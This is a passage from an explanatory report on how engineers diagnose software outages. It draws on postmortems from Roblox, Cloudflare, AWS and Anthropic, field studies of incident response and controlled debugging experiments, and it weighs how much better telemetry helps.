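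None of this research is an independent survey or before-and-after study linking better telemetry to faster or deeper diagnosis. A company the size of Microsoft could test this link properly by giving new telemetry to a randomly chosen half of its services and comparing them with the rest. The researchers would have to record the time to mitigate, how long engineers took to name a cause, whether that cause was right, and whether the same failure came back.

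## Reports of single outages in which telemetry helped, misled or failed

Incident statistics seldom show how long engineers took to work out what was wrong, or what they believed in the meantime, but some companies publish these details after a large outage. Engineers at Amazon Web Services found the source of one outage in 50 minutes. At the gaming company Roblox, engineers knew within hours which component was failing but needed two more days to find out why.

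### Roblox, October 2021

About 50 million people used Roblox every day in 2021. Its hundreds of internal services ran on more than 18,000 servers and could not find one another's addresses without HashiCorp's program Consul. Ten machines ran Consul, and one of them, the leader, copied every new piece of data to the others.

On 28 October at 13:37, Pacific time, engineers began investigating a Consul machine whose processor was unusually busy. Metrics soon showed that a typical write to Consul took two seconds instead of less than 0.3. Players had noticed nothing yet, and the engineers had already located the problem correctly. In its report, Roblox describes what they tried next, with help from HashiCorp's staff:

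| Time | Suspected cause | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October, afternoon | A slow machine | Replaced it | Writes stayed slow, and half the players dropped off |
| 28 October, evening | Too much traffic | Moved to machines with 128 processor cores instead of 64 | Writes still took two seconds |
| 29 October, 02:00–04:00 | Bad data inside Consul | Restored a copy from before the outage | Recovery, then slow writes once services reconnected |
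| 29 October, 04:00 to 30 October, 02:00 | Thousands of programs reconnecting at once | Cut Consul's workload and restored it gradually | Hours of good performance, then slow writes under a much lighter load |
| 30 October, morning | The 128-core machines | Went back to 64 cores | No improvement |
| 30 October, afternoon | A feature called streaming | Switched it off | Typical writes back to 0.3 seconds by 15:51 |

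Each failed attempt made one explanation less likely, but some also did harm. HashiCorp later found that the streaming fault was worse on the 128-core machines, so the second attempt may have aggravated the outage. Restoring the old copy of Consul's data probably left Consul with wrong information, which delayed the restart of Roblox's caches.

The engineers made their breakthrough after they stopped studying the services that used Consul and examined Consul itself. Debug logs and operating system measurements showed that writes were blocked for long periods. A profiler, a tool that shows which code is using processor time, then revealed that the machines were spending most of their time waiting for locks in the streaming code.

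Roblox had adopted streaming months earlier because it was expected to make Consul more efficient. On 27 October the company extended the feature to its traffic-routing service and gave that service 50% more machines. Streaming passed updates through fewer internal channels than the older method, so when reads and writes were both very heavy, the writes queued behind a single channel. The change had run for a day without trouble, so it stands out much more in hindsight than it did during the outage.

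Switching off streaming helped, but writes were still slow whenever certain machines became the leader, and nobody knew why. The engineers kept those machines from staying leader and turned to restarting the rest of Roblox.

HashiCorp found the second cause only in the days after the outage. Consul stored its log of recent operations using a library called BoltDB, which kept a list of the empty space in its file. The file had grown to 4.2 gigabytes but held only 489 megabytes of data, so the list had grown to 7.8 megabytes. BoltDB wrote out the whole list every time Consul added an entry of 16 kilobytes or less, which made each small write nearly 500 times larger.

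Since both faults slowed writes, fixing BoltDB first might have looked like another failed attempt. Engineers could not tell the two causes apart from the ordinary metrics. Roblox later added measurements of Consul's and BoltDB's performance.

The engineers also lacked some of their usual telemetry, because critical monitoring systems depended on Consul and failed with it. Roblox writes that this severely hampered the early work, but it mainly blames the length of the outage on the difficulty of diagnosing two faults deep inside Consul. It is unknown how many hours the missing data would have saved.

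The streaming fix came about 50 hours after the first symptom, two-thirds of the way through the outage. Complex causes seldom explained the delays in the Microsoft Teams incidents, but one such cause can keep a company offline for days.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites, and its software scores each visitor on how likely it is to be a bot. The software reads a file that lists the traits it considers, called "features". A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to every machine in its network.

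At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on that database. Matthew Prince's *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025) explains that the change gave the query access to a second copy of the same tables, so the query began to return duplicate rows. The scoring software normally used about 60 features and had room for 200. When a file with more than 200 arrived, the software that handled web traffic crashed, and visitors got error pages.

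The first errors reached customers at 11:28. An automated test caught them at 11:31, and engineers were investigating a minute later. But the errors then came and went, because the engineers were introducing the permissions change gradually, and a query produced a bad file only if it ran on an updated part of the database. If a third of the database had the change, for example, the network would have had a one-in-three chance of failing in any five-minute period, and would usually have recovered by itself soon afterwards.

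Prince calls this very unusual for an internal error, and it led the engineers to suspect an attack. Then, in what turned out to be a coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which tells customers about outages, also went down. The page ran entirely outside Cloudflare's systems, so an internal fault should not have affected it. In the company's chat room, engineers worried that a recent series of very large attacks was continuing.

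The engineers had good reason to take the coincidence seriously. Suppose they first thought an attack and an internal fault equally likely, and that the status page would fail in half of all attacks but in only one in 100 internal faults. Its failure would then make an attack 50 times as likely as an internal fault. They were wrong to conclude that Cloudflare was under attack, even though this reasoning is sound and the page really had failed. More telemetry from Cloudflare's own network would not have explained why a page hosted elsewhere had failed.

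The first symptom, in Workers KV, was also misleading. Many of Cloudflare's products use this storage service, and until 13:05 engineers tried to fix it by limiting traffic and accounts. Workers KV was failing only because its requests passed through the same crashing software. Routing those requests around the software reduced the damage before anyone had found the cause.

By 13:37, a little over two hours after the first errors, the engineers were confident that the feature file had caused them. They stopped the production of new files at 14:24 and had distributed a good one by 14:30. All services were working at 17:06.

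The five-minute rhythm was a clue only for someone who knew which jobs ran every five minutes and which of them could affect the whole network. The crash message that Prince reproduces was less helpful, because it shows that some operation returned an error but not that a file was too long.

Some of Cloudflare's machines still ran an older version of the software, which did not crash but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites that blocked suspected bots therefore turned away real people while the error charts stayed flat. Elsewhere, Cloudflare's debugging tools attached extra information to every unexpected error, and there were so many errors that this used enough processing power to slow the network.

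### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

The Northern Virginia outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, is a strong example of engineers diagnosing a complex system quickly. At 23:48 Pacific time on 19 October, customers and other AWS services became unable to open new connections to DynamoDB, a database that much of AWS depends on. By 00:38, engineers had traced the problem to DNS, the system that translates a service's name into network addresses, where DynamoDB's record had become empty.

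The fault behind the empty record was intricate. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that a program called the Planner regularly writes new lists of addresses, and three independent copies of a program called the Enactor put them into effect. The outage needed this sequence:

1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use, and then ran into unusual delays.
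2. A second Enactor put a much newer list into effect and began deleting old ones.
3. The first Enactor, relying on a check that was now out of date, replaced the newer list with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted that old list, which removed every address from DynamoDB's record.

Engineers did not need to know this sequence to see that the record was empty. The failure was also total and constant, which probably made it easier to locate than Cloudflare's. They restored the record by 02:25, and customers could connect to DynamoDB again by 02:40. What followed lasted much longer:

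| Time, 20 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | The system that manages AWS's physical servers starts reconnecting to them and jams |
| 04:14 | Engineers limit incoming work and restart selected machines |
| 05:28 | The servers are back under management, but new virtual machines wait for network settings |
| 06:52 | Monitoring detects failing health checks on load balancers, which spread traffic among machines |
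| 09:36 | Engineers stop the automatic removal of load-balancing capacity |
| 10:36 | Network settings arrive at normal speed |
| 13:50 | Customers can start virtual machines normally |
| 14:20 | AWS's stated end of the event |

The management system jammed at 02:25 because it had to renew its temporary leases on a huge number of servers at once. AWS gives no figures, but suppose the system can process 100 renewals a minute and abandons any that take longer than ten minutes. If 5,000 requests arrive together, it finishes 1,000 in time. The other 4,000 expire and rejoin the queue, so the system keeps working on requests that are about to expire. AWS emptied the real queue by restarting the management system's machines.

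The health checks then failed some healthy new machines because their network settings had not arrived yet. Automation responded by taking working capacity out of service, and the checks kept alternating between failure and success. Customers got connection errors for more than an hour before monitoring detected the problem.

Engineers located the original fault in 50 minutes of an event that lasted more than 14 hours, but they could not tell from that fault what the system would do once they repaired it. The event was largely over by 14:20, though AWS did not finish repairing some customers' data warehouses until 04:05 the next morning.

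Better records of normal operation might not have helped them either, because the management system does not normally lose so many leases at once. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. It has since promised tests of the recovery process, which are a way to learn what the records did not contain.

### Anthropic, August and September 2025

Users of Claude, a family of language models from the company Anthropic, began complaining in August 2025 that its answers had become worse. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), there were three separate bugs, which overlapped:

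| Fault | Effect | Models affected | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; routing logic fixed 4 September |
| Wrong server setting | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and syntax errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| Compiler bug | The likeliest next word sometimes disappeared from consideration | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From late August; undone 4 to 12 September |

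Ordinary service metrics are poorly suited to detecting this kind of failure, because a bad answer can arrive on time and without an error. Anthropic's evaluations, which are sets of test questions that measure the quality of a model's answers, failed to detect the decline too, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

The routing error initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. Suppose an evaluation of 1,000 questions normally gives 80% correct answers, and a misrouted question has a 70% chance of a correct one. The error would lower the expected score by 0.08 points, while chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of requests. That would lower the expected score by 1.6 points, which is still hard to distinguish from chance in a single run. An evaluation can also only measure a routing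 error if its questions go through the same routing as customers' requests.

The routing was "sticky", so after one request had gone to the wrong server, the next ones from that user probably would too. An average over all requests hid how the errors were concentrated on particular users. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

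Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading answers that would have helped them reproduce the bugs. Willison's *Anthropic* (2025), a post on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, quotes Anthropic's explanation that these controls, which protect users, limit when engineers can look at conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback.

According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints were contradictory. Negative reports jumped on 29 August, the day a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic had no clear way to connect online complaints with recent changes, so its engineers didn't immediately see the link.

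The compiler bug was the hardest to diagnose. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug's behaviour changed depending on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden the bug until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

Users finally exposed the decline, and in *Model output quality* (2025), a series of incident notices, Anthropic thanks them for detailed reports that helped it identify and isolate the bugs. Engineers never reproduced the compiler bug on Sonnet 4. They undid the change there as a precaution, so the company's explanation for that model was plausible but unconfirmed.

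Afterwards, Anthropic developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a test for unexpected characters, which should catch the same symptom if it returns.

### A similar failure in 2026

A second wave of complaints, this time about Claude Code, began in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again attributes them to three overlapping changes. On 4 March, the company reduced how much Claude reasoned by default. A change on 26 March was meant to delete old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour, but a bug repeated the deletion at every later turn. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which made Claude's code worse.

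The bug in the middle change got past human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and trial use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Meanwhile Claude kept working on users' code with less and less record of its reasons for earlier steps, so it repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

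The instruction about short answers had also passed weeks of testing. Engineers found its effect by removing lines from Claude's standing instructions to see what each one did, and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

Users seem to have found problems in their own records before Anthropic reached its conclusions. The blog rentierdigital reports that one user's audit of 6,852 sessions appeared three weeks before Anthropic confirmed any of the findings, although Anthropic disputed some of the interpretations. Fortune (2026) reports that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic says that the early complaints were hard to tell apart from normal variation in feedback, and that its evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first. It had promised more sensitive evaluations half a year earlier.

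AI may make such bugs easier to catch. When Anthropic later gave its Opus 4.7 model the faulty change and the surrounding code, it found the bug; the older Opus 4.6 did not. But the engineers already knew which change to show it. It is less clear whether Opus 4.7 would have picked out that bug among everything else awaiting review, which also depends on how many false alarms it would have raised.

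### Were the outages of November 2026 connected?

People outside a company have much less information about an outage than its engineers. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA). Many people wondered whether the outages had a common cause. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that the government and the companies said there was no evidence of a link or a cyberattack.

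The published explanations were brief. Microsoft cited a "latent defect" in a network fix, JPMorgan Chase a software bug, and Apple an internal update. The NSA's network went down during maintenance, which the director of national intelligence attributed to urgent patching after AI had helped find security flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Hurried patching could in principle connect several of the outages, but the PHP alert can't explain Microsoft's defect, because the alert came in October and Microsoft had begun deploying the faulty fix over the summer.

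An FAA outage stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours on 13 November, and several explanations appeared within days. The transportation secretary blamed a faulty router during routine maintenance (Boggs, 2026, *What caused the FAA ground stop?*). Unnamed sources blamed a network update that caused a reboot and a crash (CBS News, 2026, *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*). The agency attributed the outage to a flood of data from two sites (Halldale, 2026, *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*). On 20 November, officials still expected to announce the root cause (Gunn, 2026, *FAA to announce root cause of outage that led ground stoppage*).

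These accounts could all describe one chain of events, in which an update made a router restart and the restart set off a flood of data. Outsiders couldn't check this without the FAA's logs.

The timing of the outages is weak evidence that they were connected. Gunawi and colleagues' collection of unplanned outages from 2009 to 2015 has about seven a month at only 32 services. Most were surely smaller than those of November 2026, but across all the world's large organisations, some weeks will have several large ones by chance. Testing for a common cause would require comparing the organisations' private records of what they changed and when.

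### What companies choose to publish

Large outages are more likely to get a public report. AWS commits to publishing one when a failure has broad and significant effects on customers, for example when a significant share of a service's infrastructure fails. A small fault would not qualify, even if it puzzled engineers for a month. Anthropic said in 2025 that it doesn't usually share so much technical detail and was doing so because of the scope and complexity of the problems. Roblox's 73-hour outage is a poor guide to the typical incident, which may last half an hour.

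Selection may also work in the other direction. A company can write a satisfying report only if it has found an explanation, so unexplained failures are probably even scarcer in public reports than in internal databases. Anthropic's admission that it could not reproduce a bug on Sonnet 4 is unusual, and the same report covers two other faults that the company could explain.

Companies also have reputations and customers to protect. Anthropic stresses in its 2025 and 2026 reports that it never degrades its models on purpose, which outsiders can't verify from the reports. The more embarrassing details are easier to believe, because a company gains little by inventing them. Roblox, for example, reported that its monitoring system depended on the system it monitored, and that it made four wrong diagnoses.

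People write these reports after learning what caused the outage. Roblox published its report two and a half months after the outage and numbered its wrong diagnoses from one to four, as if the engineers had held one theory at a time. During the outage, different people probably suspected different things, and some may have suspected streaming early on. Prince's report, written the same day, preserves more of the confusion, including a picture of the chat in which engineers worried about an attack.

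Prince's report on the Cloudflare outage is careful but leaves two discrepancies unexplained. It gives the start of the outage as 11:20 in one place and 11:28 in another. It also says the feature file doubled in size, but doubling about 60 features gives about 120, which is under the limit of 200. The file must have grown more than threefold, or the usual number of features must have been higher than 60. Readers can't tell which from the report, though someone with Cloudflare's logs could find out in a few minutes.

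## Field studies of how engineers work out what went wrong

Companies' outage reports usually explain what went wrong but omit most of the search for the cause. Researchers have reconstructed some of these searches from chat logs, interviews and engineers' own step-by-step accounts. The engineers in these studies guessed at a cause, checked it and corrected their understanding of the system. They rarely found the answer just by reading records, and they often changed the running software before they were sure what was wrong.

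### Three incidents at the STELLA workshop

About 20 people from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University took part in the STELLA workshop in New York in March 2017. Each of the three companies presented an incident it had chosen, and the other participants questioned its engineers about it. The SNAFUcatchers report describes all three incidents.

In one of them, a system of several servers that normally started without trouble was starting extremely slowly. On the main server, even `ls`, which only lists files, took minutes. The engineers found nothing unusual on any of the servers, and the internal network seemed to be working normally. They reconfigured the network so they could start the system from a backup server. This seemed to work, but then the backup slowed down too, and the company began preparing for a major outage.

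The trouble came from Logstash, a program that received log messages from the main server and was now processing them only occasionally. Unsent messages filled the main server's network buffers, and the server's own logging began to stall. This would normally have done little harm, but the company had also installed snoopy, a program that intercepted every command an operator typed and wrote it to the log. The company used these records as an audit trail for compliance and a timeline for reviewing incidents. With the log stalled, every command hung until snoopy's attempt to write to it timed out.

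The engineers got the system started by killing Logstash, but they did not consider a cause downstream of the server until late in the response. Snoopy, the tool for recording incidents, had helped to cause this one. It slowed down their investigation as well as the startup, because an engineer whose commands take three minutes each can run only 20 in an hour.

In another incident, engineers changed the instructions for building a single test server. An automatic update process picked up the change and began installing an incompatible version of Apache, the program that served the company's web pages, on several hundred machines. The engineers had believed that setting up one server could not affect the others. Some of their monitoring tools also depended on Apache and stopped working when it failed, much as Roblox's monitoring did when Consul failed. The site kept running on a few machines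 whose broken update process had left the old version in place.

The third company's service for building and testing software had stalled. Engineers shut down its worker machines and restarted it, which helped for a while, but then the same alert went off. They suspected a message queue that an outside supplier hosted. The supplier's console showed the queue as healthy, and the supplier assured them that the fault was elsewhere. The engineers moved to a new queue anyway, and the service recovered. The recovery is good evidence that they had located the fault, but the supplier did not explain what had gone wrong.

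### What the engineers relied on

All three incidents surprised the experts who handled them, mostly because parts of the system depended on one another in ways nobody had realized. SNAFUcatchers distinguishes ordinary surprises, which fit an engineer's beliefs about the system, from "fundamental" surprises, which prove those beliefs wrong. A disk that fills up overnight is an ordinary surprise, and a better alert can prevent the next one. An engineer who learns that an audit tool can freeze every command has to rethink how the system works, and she could not have written an alert for it beforehand. SNAFUcatchers thinks software incidents are often fundamental surprises.

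The engineers first looked widely for anything odd, then quickly formed, tested and abandoned several explanations. Their mental models were incomplete but good enough to suggest where to look next, and the engineers corrected them as they went. SNAFUcatchers quotes the view that engineers' collective skill lies in "being able to update our model efficiently and appropriately", rather than in having a good model to start with.

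All the companies had sophisticated monitoring, but when something was broken or confusing, the engineers mostly used the command line to run commands and search the raw logs, even though the logs were often too long to read comfortably. They treated monitoring tools as indirect or even opaque by comparison. Logs also list events in order, which makes it easier to work out what led to what, as long as the clocks are synchronized.

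This preference is weaker evidence against dashboards than it may seem. Engineers may already have got what they needed from a dashboard before opening a terminal, and some of the monitoring had failed in the Apache incident. Tools for querying wide event records were also fairly new in 2017.

The companies kept written postmortems too, but few people consulted them. One person called the library of past incidents a "write-only memory".

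### Choosing among explanations

Allspaw (2015), in *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, studied a single outage in much more detail. On 4 December 2014, during a busy shopping period, Etsy's online marketplace stopped showing customers a personalised homepage. According to a blog summary of the thesis, *Trade-offs under pressure* (2020), the team responsible for the homepage was in a conference room at the time, starting a talk about that feature.

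Allspaw identified three rules of thumb in the engineers' diagnosis. They first looked for a recent software change that coincided with the problem. When they found none, they considered anything they could imagine contributing to it. To choose a direction, they went with whatever came to mind most easily, because the symptoms resembled either a recent incident or an old one that had been hard to diagnose. A fourth rule, for repairs, was to trust a colleague's review of a code change more than automated tests.

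Starting with recent changes makes sense, since Google attributes most of its outages to them. Relying on whatever comes to mind saves time when failures repeat, but it can mislead, as when Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack in November 2025. One outage at Etsy isn't enough to tell how often the rule helps or does harm.

Grayson (2019), in *Approaching Overload*, compared four incidents donated by members of SNAFUcatchers. She worked through the engineers' chat messages in order and marked each point at which someone proposed an explanation, revised their idea of the system or intervened. She charted the explanations against the signals the engineers were getting from the system. The engineers were typically considering several explanations at once, and sometimes had to give up one they had considered confirmed.

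Overload contributed to all four incidents. It spread between components and was hard to see, and its effects could appear far from its source. Grayson suggests giving a team member or a software tool the job of widening the range of explanations the team considers. This could help when nobody has proposed the real cause.

Her records included the messages the engineers typed to each other but not the computer logs, so she couldn't tell from them how often an engineer had the decisive evidence on screen and overlooked it.

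### The cost of working together

No one person knows a whole system, so a difficult incident draws in more people. Laura Maguire studied the mental effort they spend coordinating with each other. According to USENIX's *The Secret Lives of SREs*, she examined 62 incident responses at four organisations over three years. In *Controlling the cognitive costs of coordination during incident response*, she describes spending two summers at IBM observing, interviewing and debriefing the teams that keep its key services running.

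One incident that Maguire describes began with error messages at 9:22 a.m. In less than seven minutes, the engineers proposed eight explanations and discarded five. Within ten minutes, ten people were responding, and they had also contacted the support teams of three other services and posted to a channel with 4,700 users.

Maguire's main finding is that coordination takes effort that engineers would otherwise spend on the problem. Newcomers can scroll through the chat history to find out which explanations are still open, but they often ask for a briefing instead. An engineer who spends five minutes briefing each of nine newcomers loses 45 minutes of her own investigation. When these interruptions became too disruptive, engineers moved to smaller side channels to think, which left everyone else uninformed. Many companies put one person in charge of an incident to keep order, but Maguire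 found that this person can become a bottleneck when events move quickly.

*Adaptive Tactics in Software Operations* used chat transcripts, monitoring records and interviews to examine why engineers asked for help during four incidents. They asked others to help diagnose the problem, gather information, check their work, carry out a repair, coordinate the response or approve an action. Better telemetry could reduce the need for some of these requests, but engineers would still need approval for actions such as shutting down a database.

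### Ninety-three investigations in 1,740 steps

A much larger study comes from Sruthi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying the Fight Against Complexity*. They began with a pilot study of how long diagnosis takes, using a random sample of 20 public reports on outages at Google Cloud:

| Phase | Average length | Average share of the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 29.8 minutes | 10.8% |
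| Debugging | 169 minutes | 62.5% |
| Recovery | 37.2 minutes | 29.2% |

The 62.5% is an average of the percentages for each outage, so a 20-minute outage counts as much as a ten-hour one. Dividing the average debugging time by the reported average outage length of 232.8 minutes gives about 73%, so debugging seems to have taken a larger share of the longer outages. The published figures do not add up exactly, but the discrepancies are too small to change this conclusion.

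These results seem to conflict with those from Microsoft Teams, where complex causes seldom explained the delays, but the two studies measured different things. Debugging time at Google presumably includes time spent finding the right people or waiting for access, which Microsoft's researchers would have recorded in another category. Google also publishes reports on only some of its outages, and 20 is a small sample.

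For their main study, Sruthi and colleagues wanted accounts of the search itself. They collected more than 63,000 web pages about 15 widely used open-source systems and kept 93 accounts, such as blog posts, in which engineers described step by step how they had diagnosed a failure in production. Where an account gave the duration, the work had taken anywhere from hours to months. The researchers divided the accounts into 1,740 steps, about 19 per investigation:

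| Activity | Share of steps |
|---|---|
| Reasoning about causes from source code or a mental model | 36.8% |
| Looking for anomalies or correlations, with no particular mechanism in mind | 26.0% |
| Collecting new information | 12.0% |
| Intervening in the running system | 11.3% |
| Searching online or asking experts | 5.9% |
| Reproducing the failure outside production | 1.9% |

Some steps count under more than one activity, and the table leaves out the steps in which engineers confirmed an explanation (132) or rejected one (159). The percentages don't measure time. One engineer spent more than a week finding out which part of the system had interrupted a program.

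When engineers considered several explanations at once, they most often listed the places where the fault could be: another component, the environment, the input, the configuration or the code. They then reasoned through an average of only 3.5 links in the causal chain before checking their conclusions or looking for more clues. Sruthi and colleagues conclude that success depends on listing every possible immediate cause and checking often. One engineer regretted ruling out a component too early, which had wasted a lot of time. The advice is sensible, but the study has no failed investigations for comparison, so it can't show that these habits led to success.

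### When the existing records ran out

To recognise an anomaly, an engineer compares some data with a rule about what is normal. Sruthi and colleagues classified both the data and the rules, counting a rule as standard if popular monitoring tools already include it:

| | General data, such as processor load | Data specific to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 79.5% | 16.5% |
| Unusual rule | 3.4% | 0.6% |

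In one ZooKeeper failure, the rule was a simple threshold, but the engineer had to apply it to the number of entries stored inside ZooKeeper. In a failure of the data-query system Hive, the data were ordinary. One process was running and another was not, and either fact alone would have been normal. The engineer saw a problem because she knew that the two should not occur together.

Existing tools therefore cover 96% of the checks that engineers made. But a tool can't check data that nobody has collected, and 17.1% of the data was specific to the system. Engineers needed such data both early and late in their investigations. The average investigation had about five exploratory steps. If each step independently had a 17.1% chance of needing system-specific data, about 60% of investigations would need some. The 96% also includes only checks that an engineer had already decided to make, and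 software would have to pick those out from thousands of possible ones.

A failure of the database HBase shows how an engineer can work out which data to collect. HBase was breaking up a large read into many small ones and opening new network connections for them. The source code showed that this could happen only if the connection had failed or the program had jumped backwards in the file. A failed connection would have left an error in the log, but there was none, so the engineer added a log line to record the position of each jump. The positions should have looked random, but they kept differing by exactly 33. The engineer recognised 33 as the size of the header on an HBase data block, and suspected that two threads were interfering with each other's place in the file.

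The old log ruled out one explanation, and the new line gave a clue to the other. But someone who did not know HBase well would not have understood what the number 33 meant.

In 8% of the 209 steps in which engineers collected information (about 17 steps), the data they wanted had existed during the failure but was gone by the time they looked, often because the system had recovered automatically. One engineer suspected that a flood of log messages had exhausted a program's memory, but no longer had the log files from just before the failure. Better tools could prevent some of these losses, for example by copying the data to another machine as soon as something goes wrong.

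Charts were more useful in these investigations than the STELLA findings might suggest. Metrics supplied 29.7% of the data that engineers checked for anomalies, and logs 34.7%. In one case, several machines hosting the data store etcd were running out of memory. The engineer looked for a leak in the code but found no satisfactory explanation. The machines' memory charts made the cause clear. Memory use peaked on one machine after another because each machine that failed passed the same heavy task to the next.

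### Changing the system to understand it

Engineers intervened in the running system in 196 steps, almost as often as they collected new information. In 51.5% of these interventions, they were still unsure of the cause:

| Intervention | Share of interventions | Made while unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the configuration | 45.4% | 53% |
| Restarting something | 22.4% | 82% |
| Changing the source code | 18.4% | 19% |
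| Giving an operator's command, such as killing a process | 13.3% | 54% |
| Upgrading software | 8.2% | 62% |
| Replacing hardware | 1.0% | 0% |

Restarting software can test whether it is causing a problem, which observation alone often can't establish. One engineer was investigating slow writes to the JournalNodes, the machines that keep a record of changes to a Hadoop file system. The engineer restarted the JournalNode software to find out whether it was at fault. The writes were still slow, which ruled that explanation out.

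Sruthi and colleagues infer that engineers make most interventions to diagnose the problem. That may go too far, because an engineer who is unsure of the cause may restart a server simply in the hope that it will work again, although the restart can still provide evidence. *dear researchers* (2026), a paper on the blog Surfing Complexity, emphasises the pressure on people responding to incidents. Every minute of downtime costs money, and the changes they are willing to make depend on how bad things are at the time.

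A fix based on a wrong explanation can make a problem worse. A Hadoop cluster stores copies of its files on many machines, and a central program called the NameNode chooses where each copy goes. In one case, this choice had become slow. The engineer saw that the NameNode checked every machine in the cluster for the right type of storage, and that it acquired and released a lock for each check. Locks can make other work wait, so the engineer thought they were the cause and removed the lock from the code in production, after which the NameNode became completely overloaded.

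The real cause was a shortage of usable machines with the right type of storage. The NameNode kept failing to find enough of them, and went through the whole cluster again for each new attempt. In a cluster of 1,000 machines, for example, finding three would take 3,000 checks if every attempt succeeded, but about 150,000 if only one in 50 did. Without the lock, the NameNode could repeat this pointless work faster, until it had used all its processor capacity.

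Both explanations fitted the slowness but led to opposite predictions about removing the lock. Sruthi and colleagues recommend that before any intervention, engineers ask what it would do if a rival explanation were true. Asking this might have prevented the overload, if the engineer had thought of the rival explanation. Engineers at the STELLA workshop likewise considered an action much riskier when they did not know the cause of the problem.

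Only about five of the 196 interventions (2.6%) had bad consequences. The true rate may be higher, since people are probably less keen to publish accounts of making an outage worse. In another 3.1%, engineers wanted to intervene but had no means of doing so. One engineer wanted to lengthen a queue that was rejecting requests, but the software had no setting for its length.

Engineers reproduced the failure outside production before finding its cause in only about 11% of cases, although experimenting on a copy would be safer. Some failures develop too slowly to reproduce. In one cluster, a program ran short of memory and restarted about once every six months. The engineer took a snapshot of the memory of another machine with the same problem and found many objects that the program should have deleted. A leak this slow was probably in code that seldom ran, so the engineer looked at how the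 program handled errors and found a routine that skipped part of its clean-up. A report in the project's public bug tracker confirmed the diagnosis. The engineer explained the failure without intervening in the system, but needed information from the memory snapshot that ordinary logs and metrics would not have contained.

### Who tells these stories

Like companies' outage reports, these blog posts mostly describe failures that somebody managed to explain, so Sruthi and colleagues' figures may make existing tools look better than they are. Failed investigations, which may have needed data that no one could get or a check that no one thought of, would mostly be missing from the sample.

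Many of the authors were also highly skilled, and some had decades of experience, so newcomers with the same records might have done worse.

These accounts, like Roblox's, may also make the work seem more orderly than it was. One author admitted leaving out a mistake in reasoning, and others may have done the same without saying so. Chat logs are less vulnerable to hindsight because people write them during the incident. But the logs omit what engineers say aloud, and STELLA's participants reported that face-to-face conversation was part of every response.

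The smaller studies have a different bias. The companies at STELLA chose which incidents to present, and in all three, engineers had prevented or limited an outage. Allspaw was a senior manager at Etsy, the company he studied. Grayson was at Ohio State, where Woods works, and got her cases through SNAFUcatchers. These researchers share a theory that emphasises surprise and human skill, so their agreement does not strongly confirm it.

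Sruthi and colleagues, mostly at Purdue University, used a different method and had no evident stake in that theory. They also found that engineers consider several explanations at once and correct their models as they go. This agreement makes the two findings more credible than the reported preference for the command line, which rests mainly on STELLA's three incidents.

None of these researchers gave some engineers better records than others and compared the results. An engineer may read raw logs because they are the best evidence available, or because she learned to work that way years ago. A researcher watching her can't tell which is true, or how much sooner she would have found the cause with a different tool.

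## Controlled tests of diagnosis by people and by AI

In a controlled test of diagnosis, the researchers already know the fault, usually because they caused it. They can score each answer as right or wrong and give the same fault to people or AI models that have different records and tools. Field studies of engineers at work can't do either, and they mostly describe searches that ended in an explanation, while controlled tests also count those that failed.

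### People debugging with logs and with traces

Yuan and colleagues' user study showed that extra error messages help people diagnose failures faster. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2018), in *Fault Analysis and Debugging of Microservice Systems*, asked a similar question about traces. They surveyed industry developers about past faults and built TrainTicket, a rail-booking application with about 40 services, to reproduce 22 of them.

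Developers then debugged the faults in three ways, from the most basic to the most advanced: searching the raw logs, using software that gathers and displays the logs, and studying diagrams of traces. Zhou and colleagues concluded that tracing and visualisation could improve on the methods companies were using, as long as developers had a suitable strategy, such as comparing the trace of a failed request with that of a successful one.

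Traces suit some of the 22 faults better than others. In one, a service sent several messages without waiting for replies, and they took effect in the wrong order. Each service's log can look normal, but comparing two traces shows that the order changed. In another, a Java program's memory setting conflicted with its container's limit. A diagram of calls may show that the service stopped answering, but not the conflict between the settings.

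Developers also had to decide which traces to compare, which would be even harder at a company as large as Meta. Zhou and colleagues called for tools that would suggest where to look. The experiment is good evidence that better records can help people locate faults involving several services, but weaker evidence of how much they help in a system too large for anyone to know well.

### A processor recorded completely

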